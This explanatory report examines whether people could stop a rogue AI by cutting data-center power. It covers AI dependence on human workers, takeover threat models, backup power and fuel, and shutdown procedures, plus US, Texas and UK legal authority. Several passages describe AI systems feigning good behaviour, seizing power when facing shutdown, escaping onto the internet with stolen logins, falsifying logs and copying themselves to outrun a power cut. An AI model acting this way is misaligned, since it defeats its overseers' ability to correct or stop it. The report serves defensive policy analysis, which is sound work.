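Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks poor control software is the main limit on today's humanoid robots, and that AI progress should improve it. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot whose motor wears out every week is uneconomic. He describes visiting Starship, a company that makes sidewalk delivery robots, six years earlier. The robots worked well and he expected to see them everywhere soon, but that still hasn't happened.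 Even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities, he expects that producing 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair will take 10 to 20 years.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this know-how, because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could recover the rest by reading and experimenting. Wormuth and colleagues warn of a similar problem at power companies, where a utility that lost enough experienced workers would have to spend huge sums to regain what they knew.

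An AI could become much less dependent on people without replacing every worker. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. She asked whether a future AI population might need only a few thousand people, alongside millions of robots. Lee thought not, because so many jobs need a person in a particular place. If the AI needs a mineral from Chile, someone has to be at the mine to do the work that machines cannot. He thought the total might be in the millions, or even the hundreds of millions.

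Cotra thinks this number is important for judging the risk of a takeover. Tens of millions of people are hard to coerce or deceive at once. If the number fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, willing collaborators or captives would be enough. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain, work out how many people it needs today and track that number over time.

Both forecasts concern an AI that can make everything it needs, including new chips. Supplying only its own electricity would be easier. An AI with a large stock of chips could put off making more for years, and meanwhile would need only enough robots to maintain one power plant and one data center. Its dependence on people for electricity could end well before Cotra's milestone. How much earlier depends on the same robots that she and Lee disagree about.

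### What the dependence buys

Needing people to run the power system gives a far-sighted AI a reason not to kill everyone yet, but little reason to side with humanity. Holden Karnofsky, writing in Cold Takes, expects hostile AIs to behave well most of the time while their numbers and resources grow, much as a population that hopes to overthrow its government avoids isolated, hopeless attacks. People would struggle to tell such an AI from a safe one. They could use the delay to get better at detecting misaligned AI, but the delay would also help the AI, because each year of ordinary automation would reduce the number of workers it needs.

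The AI might also take control and keep the workers. A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the forum version of Heninger's post, expects that the easiest path for a power-seeking AI would involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations. Cotra also thinks that AI systems could take over the world and hold it firmly while people still did essential physical work. Heninger's argument would be correct in such a world, but it would be little comfort, because the AI's dependence on people would protect only the workers it needed.

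The National Grid example shows that a utility can isolate key staff from a pandemic for a month at a time. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) recommends planning safe on-site housing for vital workers, which makes sense for a natural outbreak. But an AI that wanted to kill most people and keep the power on would also want those workers protected.

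Waiting is also less attractive to an AI that expects people to replace it soon. If it believes its developer will shut it down next month and train a successor with different goals, a takeover with even a modest chance of keeping one site running could look better than doing nothing. Whether killing everyone is an unacceptable gamble for an AI with long-term goals, as Heninger treats it, depends on what the AI expects to happen if it doesn't gamble.

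Depending on people for electricity does not restrain an AI that is indifferent to its own survival. For example, an AI whose only goal is to minimize future human carbon emissions could achieve it by killing everyone, and would lose nothing it cared about when the power failed. Heninger compares such cases to murder-suicide and accepts that they remain a problem.

An AI could also misjudge how much it depends on people. Another commenter on the forum version imagines an AI capable enough to seize data centers, communications and power, but not to think through the consequences. Some time after the disaster, it notices that its equipment needs maintenance and tries to contact the people who used to do it, but nobody answers and the phones no longer work.

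## What happens inside a data center when its grid power is cut?

A utility can disconnect a data center from the grid in a fraction of a second, but at most sites the computers would keep running. Owners design data centers to survive blackouts, and the backup equipment works the same way whether a storm or a government cut the power.

### From the grid to batteries to generators

The first sign of trouble is usually a drop in voltage. Most computer equipment can tolerate a small or very short drop, within limits an industry body publishes as the ITIC curve. When the voltage goes outside those limits, a data center switches to batteries and then to generators (Meier, Wright and colleagues, *Large Loads*, 2026).

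The batteries are part of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS). In one common design, the servers' power always passes through the UPS electronics, so the servers get no interruption. In another, grid power bypasses those electronics to save energy, and the UPS takes over within a few milliseconds of a fault, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). The UPS then disconnects from the grid and feeds the servers from the batteries alone. These batteries typically last 5 to 10 minutes, according to *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the internet depends on power grids. Small batteries inside the server racks last only tens of seconds. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning for 10 to 30 seconds while a diesel engine starts.

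Ordinary diesel generators take several minutes to start, according to *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (2025), though the engines in flywheel systems can start much faster. Once the generators are running steadily, transfer switches move the site's circuits from the utility to the generators. The UPS then draws power from the generators and recharges its batteries.

After that, the site runs for as long as it has fuel. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires enough for 12 hours at full design load. Shreedhar and colleagues found that one large cloud company keeps 48 hours' worth, and operators can contract for deliveries. During the Iberian blackout, data centers in Spain and Portugal switched to backup power and kept running. A site with the minimum fuel and no deliveries would have shut down about four hours before the Spanish grid recovered. Even though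 data centers stayed on, traffic at four major internet exchanges fell by 33 to 70 percent. An AI in a data center with working generators could therefore lose contact with much of the outside world.

### Why the cooling needs power too

*EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) simulates a 100-megawatt site where computing uses 80 megawatts and the motors that drive the cooling pumps, fans and chillers use 20. When the simulated voltage dipped deeply, the batteries kept the servers running but the motors disconnected.

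A real site in that state would overheat quickly. If its cooling system held 1,000 metric tons of water, the servers' 80 megawatts of heat would warm all of it by 10 degrees Celsius in less than nine minutes, even with the pumps running. Designers therefore connect the cooling to the generators, and some also put the pumps on batteries. Chips slow down and eventually switch off when they get too hot, so cutting power to the cooling is another way to stop an AI, though it is slower than cutting power to the servers and could damage them.

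### Which AI sites have backup

According to Meier and colleagues, traditional data centers typically have both generators and a UPS, cryptocurrency mines usually have neither, and AI data centers have backup power. A site that only trains models may not need a UPS, because training software regularly saves its progress in a file called a checkpoint, and a power failure erases only the work done since the last save. Without a UPS, the chips would stop at once, even if generators later restarted them. Developers can also buy only enough generators to run the cooling, storage, network and some of the chips.

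Data center operators that serve outside customers usually have to promise them near-continuous service, which gives the operators a strong reason to back up everything. Much inference happens at such sites, and a dangerous AI that could choose where to run would have reason to pick one with full backup.

Data center owners and their suppliers often keep equipment specifications confidential, and Meier and colleagues note that grid operators find it hard to predict when a site will disconnect. Officials planning a deliberate cut-off would have to get each site's wiring diagrams from its owner or send someone to inspect the site. Even at a site with no backup power, a cut-off would stop a model from running but wouldn't erase it, and anyone with access could start it again once the power returned.

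### How long the diesel lasts

A gallon of diesel contains about 40 kilowatt-hours of energy. A large generator turns a little over a third of that into electricity, or about 14 kilowatt-hours, which means it burns roughly 0.07 gallons for every kilowatt-hour it produces. A site that draws 100 megawatts, cooling included, uses 100,000 kilowatt-hours every hour:

100,000 kilowatt-hours × 0.07 gallons ≈ 7,000 gallons an hour, or 168,000 gallons a day

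An 84,000-gallon tank would therefore last 12 hours. If each tanker truck carries 7,500 gallons, the site needs about 22 deliveries a day to keep running. A 1-gigawatt campus needs ten times as much fuel, storage and trucking.

| Site's draw | Diesel per hour | 12-hour supply | 48-hour supply | Tanker trucks per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 7,000 gallons | 84,000 gallons | 336,000 gallons | 22 |
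| 1 gigawatt | 70,000 gallons | 840,000 gallons | 3.4 million gallons | 224 |

A 1-gigawatt data center would need a fuel truck every six and a half minutes, day and night. Few owners could arrange that at short notice in a regional blackout, when hospitals and other data centers would want the same fuel. But if someone deliberately cut off only one campus, the fuel depots and everyone else would still have power, so deliveries would be easier to arrange unless someone stopped the trucks.

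Diesel also lasts longer if the site uses less power. An AI that needed only 100 megawatts of a 1-gigawatt campus could shut down the other work and run a tenth of the generators. A 12-hour supply would then last five days, and a 48-hour supply would last 20. Either is long enough for an AI to copy itself elsewhere, if it still had a network connection and other computers to run on.

### When Virginia's data centers left the grid together

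The most closely studied examples of data centers continuing to run after losing grid power are in Northern Virginia. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment cut power to the line, then repeatedly tried to restore it in case the fault had cleared. The line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each short circuit lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

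About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid. The *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, found that all of the lost demand came from data centers and that no utility equipment had disconnected any of it. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reported that 60 sites were involved. Many had controls that counted voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, switched the site to backup power until someone manually reconnected it. About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid on the third dip and did not return for hours.

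A similar event in February 2025 removed another 1,500 megawatts or so. The largest came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a wire pulled free from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line. The apparent cause was overheating from badly tightened bolts, according to the preliminary findings in Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). Dominion, the local utility, recorded an initial loss of 2,970 megawatts of demand. That loss raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect about a minute later. PJM put the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of Dominion's figures and nearly 4 percent of demand on its system. Its operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned to the grid within 30.

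The computing appears to have continued through all this. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes what happens inside such a building. A switch operates, the batteries take over, the generators get a signal to start, and the site doesn't drop a single transaction. He calls that "a clean success" for the building, and thinks the industry has been slow to see it as a problem for the grid.

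NERC noted that grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a big power plant, but not for such a large and sudden loss of demand. It recommended that utilities study the risk and agree with large customers on how quickly they may reconnect. In a May 2026 alert, NERC (2026) found that grid companies generally still lacked adequate procedures for computing loads. FERC then ordered NERC to write enforceable standards by the end of the year. NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals in November, Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. PJM expects rules on keeping data centers connected through brief faults to follow in 2027. The data centers' batteries and generators would still be available for a longer outage.

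The Virginia events also show a danger in cutting off several large sites at once. If officials opened the breakers on a few gigawatt campuses in the same minute, the grid's voltage and frequency would surge the same way. Ricardo de Azevedo told Webb (2026), in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, that losing 2.6 gigawatts at once in West Texas could black out the whole region. His company sells backup systems designed to prevent such disconnections, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, and PJM's much larger grid absorbed a bigger loss. Still, grid operators would want to turn power plants down as the sites were cut off, so they would need some warning.

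### The July 2026 heatwave order

Three weeks before the largest Virginia event, the federal government tried to use data centers' ability to run without the grid. PJM expected record demand in a heatwave and asked for permission to call on backup generators. The Energy Department agreed on June 30, and on July 3 it extended the order until July 7. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) allowed PJM to direct data centers and other large customers to run their generators as a last resort, before or while it cut off ordinary customers. Hospitals, emergency call centers, water plants and similar sites were exempt. PJM nearly had to use this authority during the evening peak on July 2.

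*Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (Department of Energy, 2026) estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. A data center ordered to run its backup generators could comply without switching off any servers, as with flexible grid service. An official who wanted to stop an AI would instead have to order the data center to keep its generators off, and whether anyone has the legal authority to do that is a separate question.

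### Switching off a site from the inside

The backup equipment starts automatically, so a crew that wants to stop the chips should disable the generators before opening the utility breaker. Technicians can set the generator controls to "off", press the emergency stop on each engine or close the fuel valves. If each generator supplies 2.5 megawatts, a 100-megawatt site needs 40 of them and a 1-gigawatt campus needs 400. But several generators often share a circuit, and opening that circuit's breaker can disconnect all the generators on it at once.

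The crew can then open the utility breaker and wait. Rack batteries will run out in under a minute and ordinary UPS batteries in about ten minutes. Much larger batteries would last longer, and the crew would have to disconnect those too.

A faster method is to open the breakers between the UPS and the servers. This stops the chips immediately, whether the power is coming from the grid, a battery or a generator. According to NERC, a large central UPS is usually 2 to 5 megawatts, so a site with 80 megawatts of servers would have 16 to 40 of them, often in several buildings. If the site instead uses batteries in the racks, of 3 to 4 kilowatts each, it would have at least 20,000 of them, and the crew would do better to cut the supply to whole rows of racks and let the batteries drain.

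Some computer rooms also have an emergency power-off, a button meant for fires and electrical accidents. It disconnects the room's servers from every power source, including the UPS, and usually also stops the cooling equipment. This is the closest thing to the red button people imagine, but it normally covers only one room of a much larger site. Some owners leave it out because pressing it by mistake can shut down everything in the room.

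Most of these controls are behind the owner's fences and locked doors, and the people who know how to use them are the owner's electricians and facility engineers. Police or soldiers could force their way in, but they would need someone to show them which breakers to open. Many breakers and generators also accept commands from building-management software. An AI that had taken over that software might close a breaker again or restart a generator, so a crew would have to switch the equipment to manual control and padlock the breakers open, as electricians already do when they work on a circuit.

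The utility can cut power without entering the site by opening breakers at its own substation. It has to find every line that feeds the data center, and the data center may also be supplying power from its end. On July 22, Dominion recorded one data center feeding current back into the broken line. The only other option for outsiders who cannot get past the fence is to stop fuel trucks at the gate. With grid power cut and deliveries stopped, a site running on diesel at full load would go dark after 12 hours if it stored the industry minimum, or after 48 hours if it were better supplied.

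## Who can order an AI's power cut, and how fast?

A crew needs either the owner's consent or an overriding order to open the breakers at a data center. In most cases, the company running a dangerous AI system would probably switch it off itself. If the company refuses, does not answer or believes that nothing is wrong, officials would have to compel it to act or make the local utility cut its power.

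### Six responses, with the power cut last

Jeff Colgan, a political scientist at Brown University, led the October 2026 study that found US officials could not cut an AI's power both quickly and lawfully. Colgan and colleagues arrange possible responses to an out-of-control AI on a ladder with six rungs.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI's activity | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
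| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It holds accounts or passwords that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
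| 5 | Force other companies to cut the facility's network links | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | They miss one path, or the legal authority turns out not to fit |
| 6 | Cut the facility's grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Cutting the grid connection comes last because it is the least precise and most disruptive response. A data center may be running a hospital's records and a bank's payments alongside the dangerous AI, and opening the utility breaker stops all of them.

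There are already signs that the first two rungs can fail. Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents in tests may be able to get around monitoring, and that agents have obtained and used credentials their operators did not know about. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The models were unchecked on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). OpenAI has since overhauled its response system, and Scribner reports that the company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These could work much faster than any official, but only on computers that OpenAI controls.

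Colgan and colleagues describe four situations in which officials might need to order a power cut. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to, because the AI is operating on its own. The AI may have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control of the AI.

These failures are not independent. Suppose each of the first five responses had a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures were unrelated, all five would fail together once in 100,000 cases. But an AI that fed its operators false monitoring data could defeat most of the responses with one deception, because nobody would see a reason to start them. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI would try to bring about all four situations at once, by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who could order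 a shutdown. The last response is therefore more likely to be needed than a simple count of the safeguards before it would suggest.

### An agent on rented computers

The study's main example is a moderately capable AI. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center, which many companies share. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It then starts to extract payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders do. It also gives the firm falsified logs that show nothing unusual.

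Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderate danger. They expect that officials might quickly disregard legal and organizational obstacles in a civilizational emergency. In a minor incident, the firm would deal with the problem. The law matters most between these extremes, when the harm is serious enough to justify a shutdown but not so obvious that everyone will ignore the rules.

Nobody in the example is in a good position to act. The developer's license restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The firm sees nothing wrong in its logs. It pays its rent on time, and the building's operator could be sued for cutting it off without cause. The utility's customer is probably the building's operator, so the utility may never have heard of the firm or the agent. If the utility cut the power at its breaker, it would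 also cut off every other tenant in the building.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order can fail, including that the agent may be hard to physically locate, that backup power can keep a site running without the grid, and that it may be unclear which laws and institutions apply. Each one makes the others worse. A judge or official will hesitate to act against a building when the evidence doesn't clearly show that the agent is inside, and a utility that expects backup generators to keep the site running has less reason to take a legal risk.

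If the companies do not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, and they consider a grid cut-off "at best a weak backstop". Robinson Meyer explains in Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) that officials might eventually get a court order under existing law, but the delay could give the agent time to copy itself.

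Courts can sometimes move quickly, since a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. In 2011 the Justice Department used such an order against Coreflood, a network of computers that criminals had infected with malicious software, to command the infected machines to stop running the software. But investigators had prepared that case in advance, and the software could not adapt to the investigation. The government also has to find a law that entitles it to sue, name a defendant and specify what the defendant must do.

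If a court order can do all that, it has an advantage over a utility's breaker. A judge could order the building's operator to shut down particular racks and keep them off, whatever their power source. This would stop the agent while leaving the hospital's records online.

Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere. To stop an agent that can, people would have to detect the problem, agree on a response, obtain an order and cut the power before the agent finished copying itself. Copying a one-terabyte model over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 13 minutes, and the agent could do it weeks before anyone noticed a problem. It would still need suitable computers at the other end. If it had them, even an excellent emergency court would probably be too slow.

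### What Texas can disconnect

Texas has rules for cutting off data centers in grid emergencies. *S.B. No. 6*, a state law that took effect in June 2025, sets standards for sites that would draw 75 megawatts or more. It applies where the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid, which is most of the state.

The law's strongest power applies when ERCOT is already shedding firm load, which means cutting off customers who normally have a right to uninterrupted service. Utilities must be able to curtail large sites that joined the grid after December 31, 2025, and must install any equipment this requires before connecting them. Certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities are exempt. Travis Kavulla, a vice president at the power company NRG, told Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat of February 2021, when millions of households lost power during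 a winter storm while nearby industrial sites kept running.

ERCOT has a second power that applies slightly earlier, once it has used nearly all the help it can buy on the market. It can then have a utility require a large site either to run its backup generators or to reduce its load. The site chooses which, so it can comply without stopping any chips, as under the July heatwave order. The law also creates a voluntary service that pays large customers to use less power, but it guarantees them at least 24 hours' notice, which is far too long to wait to stop a dangerous agent.

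All these powers exist to protect the grid. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) states that ERCOT expected 130 to 150 gigawatts of additional demand by 2030, compared with a peak of about 86 gigawatts in 2024. It adds that the state had to manage this growth to prevent reliability risks. The law applies to how much electricity a site draws and when, regardless of what its computers are doing.

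### The Crusoe ruling

The first important test of the law concerned an AI data center beside a wind farm. The Public Utility Commission of Texas decided the case on July 24, 2026, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. The wind farm, Goodnight Wind in Armstrong County, can produce 265.5 megawatts. Crusoe, a data center developer working with Google, wanted to put a 260-megawatt data center behind the wind farm's grid connection, where a similar 265-megawatt data center already had approval.

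ERCOT wanted both data centers, with a combined demand of 525.5 megawatts, to be able to disconnect completely within 30 minutes in a grid emergency. The companies called this double counting. They argued that the wind farm could never send more than 265.5 megawatts to the grid, so ERCOT had no reason to require a cut nearly twice that size. ERCOT replied that under their reading, a developer could pair a huge data center with a small generator and leave most of the data center's demand exempt from any shutdown order.

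The commission sided with ERCOT. If one data center shut down and the other kept running, the second would use the wind farm's output and none would reach the grid. Crusoe also argued that a 30-minute shutdown could break servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk the company had accepted in return for a faster connection. But it agreed that ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable".

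Under the ruling, a state regulator can require a large AI site to leave the grid within half an hour, without compensation and despite the risk to its hardware. Half an hour would be a very good response time against the agent in Colgan's example. But the order applies only in a grid emergency, and the site must disconnect from ERCOT's system but need not switch off its computers. Builders are installing 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines on the wider Crusoe site. White & Case suggests that the 30-minute rule could encourage developers to install long-lasting storage or build sites that never use the public grid. Each grid cut-off, even for ordinary reasons, gives data center owners another reason to secure power that would keep them running through the next one.

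### Federal emergency orders

The main federal power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. During a war or an electricity emergency, it lets the Secretary of Energy order temporary connections between facilities and order companies to generate, deliver or transmit power. An emergency can result from a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or "other causes".

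Officials have used Section 202(c) repeatedly in 2026 to manage data centers. An order of January 24 let ERCOT direct backup generators at data centers and other large sites to run as a last resort, just before or during the highest level of grid emergency. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) shows that ERCOT applied for the order, which took effect at once and lasted until January 27. The department gave PJM the same authority two days after the ERCOT order. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that an October order, which followed the July heatwave order, could also send large customers to backup power.

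These orders show that the federal government can act on data centers within days, and perhaps hours, when a grid operator asks. But like the Texas backup rule, they all let the computers keep running.

The department has also used section 202(c) to keep power plants open. In 2025, shortly before the owner of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close it, the department ordered the plant to stay in service, although state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure. Michigan and others challenged the order in court. The D.C. Circuit decided *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) on September 11, more than a year after the planned closing date.

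An official's order to cut off an AI would take effect long before judges gave a final ruling, but a court could suspend it quickly. A company losing millions of dollars an hour would ask for an emergency stay, which courts can grant in a day or two. The utility might also refuse to act until it knew that the order was valid.

### Could officials use a grid power against an AI?

Who can order the cut, and how fast, depends partly on what the AI is attacking. If it is attacking the grid, or causing swings in demand that threaten to black out a region, a grid operator such as ERCOT or PJM could treat the AI's data center like any other load that endangers the system.

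Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, fits that case better. If the President declares a grid security emergency in writing, the Secretary of Energy can order emergency measures to protect the grid's most important equipment. Such emergencies include malicious electronic attacks, which could plausibly include one by an AI. Lawyers could still argue about whether software acting on its own can be "malicious", and whether a data center hundreds of miles from the damaged equipment is close enough to the emergency for an order to cover it.

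If the AI is extorting hospitals and leaving the grid alone, the case for using either section is much weaker. The government could argue that a rogue AI falls under the words "or other causes" in section 202(c). But those words end a list of electricity problems, and courts usually read such a phrase as covering only similar problems. The section authorizes connecting, generating, delivering and transmitting, but it does not mention disconnecting a customer. The Supreme Court has also become skeptical of agencies that claim major new powers under old laws.

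Texas officials would have a similar problem. They could easily disconnect a new data center if a shortage forced ERCOT to shed firm load, but on a mild day with plenty of power, they would have no shortage to cite. To declare a false one, they would need grid staff to sign untrue statements and the utility to accept them. Utilities can also disconnect a customer whose wiring is dangerous, but a data center running a rogue agent may have safe wiring. Heatmap notes that the rules were not written for a computing facility whose activity could harm people thousands of miles away.

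A president facing an imminent catastrophe might order the power cut without clear legal authority and let the courts rule on it later. Colgan and colleagues allow for this, which is the best reason not to read their paper as proof that the United States would be helpless. But the people who would have to relay or carry out such an order could refuse. A shift supervisor at a utility would want to know that the call really came from the government and that the company would not be liable for the damage. An AI that could imitate voices or forge documents could make real orders look suspicious. A clear law would save time even when officials were willing to act without one.

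### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). These powers were still proposals when Colgan and colleagues published their study in late October.

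The bill would remove much of the legal uncertainty by settling who decides. It would also base the decision on the AI itself, so officials would no longer have to pretend there was a power shortage. But the developer would have to maintain the switch, which puts it on the third rung of the ladder. The developer in Colgan's example has no control over the adapted agent or the computers running it, so a switch in its own data centers would not reach them. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals in general for focusing on who should order a shutdown and neglecting how to carry it out.

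### The British amendments

Two amendments to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill go into more practical detail. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed a clause that would let the government give a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centers or of AI systems running in them. Eleven other members from several parties backed it, including two Conservatives. The House of Commons had not considered the clause by June 3, 2026, according to *Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament).

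Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then put forward a similar clause in the House of Lords. It appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers amendments that members had submitted by August 21 for the committee to consider. Under this version, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something has compromised the security or operation of an important computer network.
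2. An AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

Both versions would require data center operators to have shutdown equipment, maintain a secure channel for receiving the order, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators could not restart until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The Lords version would extend these duties to companies that deploy AI on a large scale and punish violations with up to two years in prison. It would also allow regulations that give officials the power to close premises and turn off systems themselves.

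These clauses would solve several of the problems in Colgan's example. They apply to the data center as well as the developer, and the minister would order the facility itself to shut down, so switching to backup generators would not count as compliance. But both provide only that regulations "may" create the powers, so a government could choose not to create them even if Parliament passed the clauses. The first condition also requires an existing compromise, so if investigators found an AI that was secretly planning an attack but had not yet broken into anything, the minister might have to wait. And a British order would have no direct effect on an agent in a foreign data center.

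### Abuse, sabotage and doubtful evidence

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. A government with a vague power to shut down data centers could use it against a company it disliked, or to silence a service that its critics relied on. The British wording, for example, counts "significant degradation" of national security or intelligence capabilities as a catastrophic risk, whether or not the AI acted autonomously, so a minister could stretch it to cover a lot of ordinary hacking.

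The British clauses try to limit abuse mainly through review after the event. The minister must report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. When officials step in to enforce the rules, the company can apply to the High Court, which can cancel the requirements or order compensation. Later review suits an emergency power because it does not slow the first order, and a data center can restart if the order was wrong. It gives less protection against a government that wants to silence a service for only a few days, such as the week before an election. Requiring a second official or an on-call judge to approve any shutdown longer than a few hours would help with that and add little delay.

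Another objection is that a kill switch could be insecure. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that attacks air traffic control and has changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. A shutdown command that travels through those servers would not stop it. Worse, a remote switch that can turn off every major AI system would attract foreign hackers, criminals or another AI. Hospitals and utilities that had come to rely on AI could all lose it at once.

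This is a good argument against a central electronic switch but a weak one against cutting power by hand. A breaker that someone has to operate in person has no password to steal, and an attacker who wanted to trip a hundred of them would need a hundred people in the right places. Cutting power by hand is slower, though, because a technician may need an hour to reach the site, while a remote command arrives in a fraction of a second. A government that wanted both speed and security would probably want both kinds of switch, for different emergencies.

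Doubt about the evidence may cause the longest delay. In a RAND exercise on rogue AI agents, uncertainty about who was behind an attack slowed the participants' decisions. Each suspect calls for a different response. If a foreign government is responsible, officials have to think about retaliation and war. If criminals are using a stolen account, the police can arrest them and the provider can close the account. Shutting down the AI's computers looks like the obvious solution only if the AI is acting alone. In Colgan's example, the victims would see the same break-ins and demands for money they would expect from an ordinary criminal gang, and the firm responsible would honestly deny that anything was wrong.

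Officials could shorten this delay by identifying only which computers the attack is coming from, and working out later whether a person or an AI was directing them. That may be enough to justify a temporary shutdown. The British clauses take roughly this approach by covering both autonomous and non-autonomous uses of AI. That wording also makes them easier to abuse, and it seems hard to write a trigger that is both quick to establish and hard to abuse. One compromise would be to require less evidence for steps that are easy to reverse. Officials could cut an agent's network access for an hour on fairly weak evidence, but require much more before shutting down a whole campus, because of the economic damage.

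### Keeping a cut-off usable

If a grid cut-off is a weak backstop, governments might do better to focus on other safeguards. Supporters of energy controls reply that such controls are valuable because they fail in different ways from the others. Safety tests can miss a dangerous ability, competition can push developers to cut corners, and smugglers can get around chip controls, but a smuggled chip still needs electricity. Off-grid generation and small, scattered sites would defeat an energy control but not necessarily the other safeguards, so an AI would have to overcome several unrelated obstacles. This argument is sound as long as the failures are separate, but one successful deception about whether there is an emergency would weaken all the safeguards.

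Requiring disclosure would be an inexpensive first step. Texas already requires large new sites to tell their utility about on-site backup, and the utility passes this information on to ERCOT. But the rule covers only generators that can together supply at least half of a site's demand and cannot export power to the grid. A campus with backup for 40 percent of its load would not have to report it under this rule, even though a dangerous AI might need much less power than that. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott also ordered an audit of the data centers waiting to join the Texas grid. The audit covers how each project will get its power and who owns or controls the project. For an emergency shutdown, officials would also need to know which companies rent space in a building, where every power source connects and whom to call at any hour.

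A shutdown order also has to cover the power that a site generates itself. The simplest order would require the operator to cut power to the computers, whatever its source, and to keep the generators and batteries disconnected until officials agree to a restart. Utility law is a poor basis for this, because a utility's authority generally ends at the customer's meter. A condition in a building permit or operating license could cover the whole site, even if the data center never connects to the grid.

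Some proposals would prevent software from controlling the power switch. Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, suggests fitting power inputs with simple mechanical breakers that have no internet connection. They would trip automatically in an emergency, so that neither governments nor AI companies could choose which systems to shut off. Mechanical breakers are sensible because even a very intelligent AI can't send current through an open one, but making them trip automatically is much harder. An isolated breaker can respond to something physical, such as too much current, but a rogue AI may draw the same amount of power as a well-behaved one. A person or sensor would therefore have to signal the emergency, and an AI could try to deceive either.

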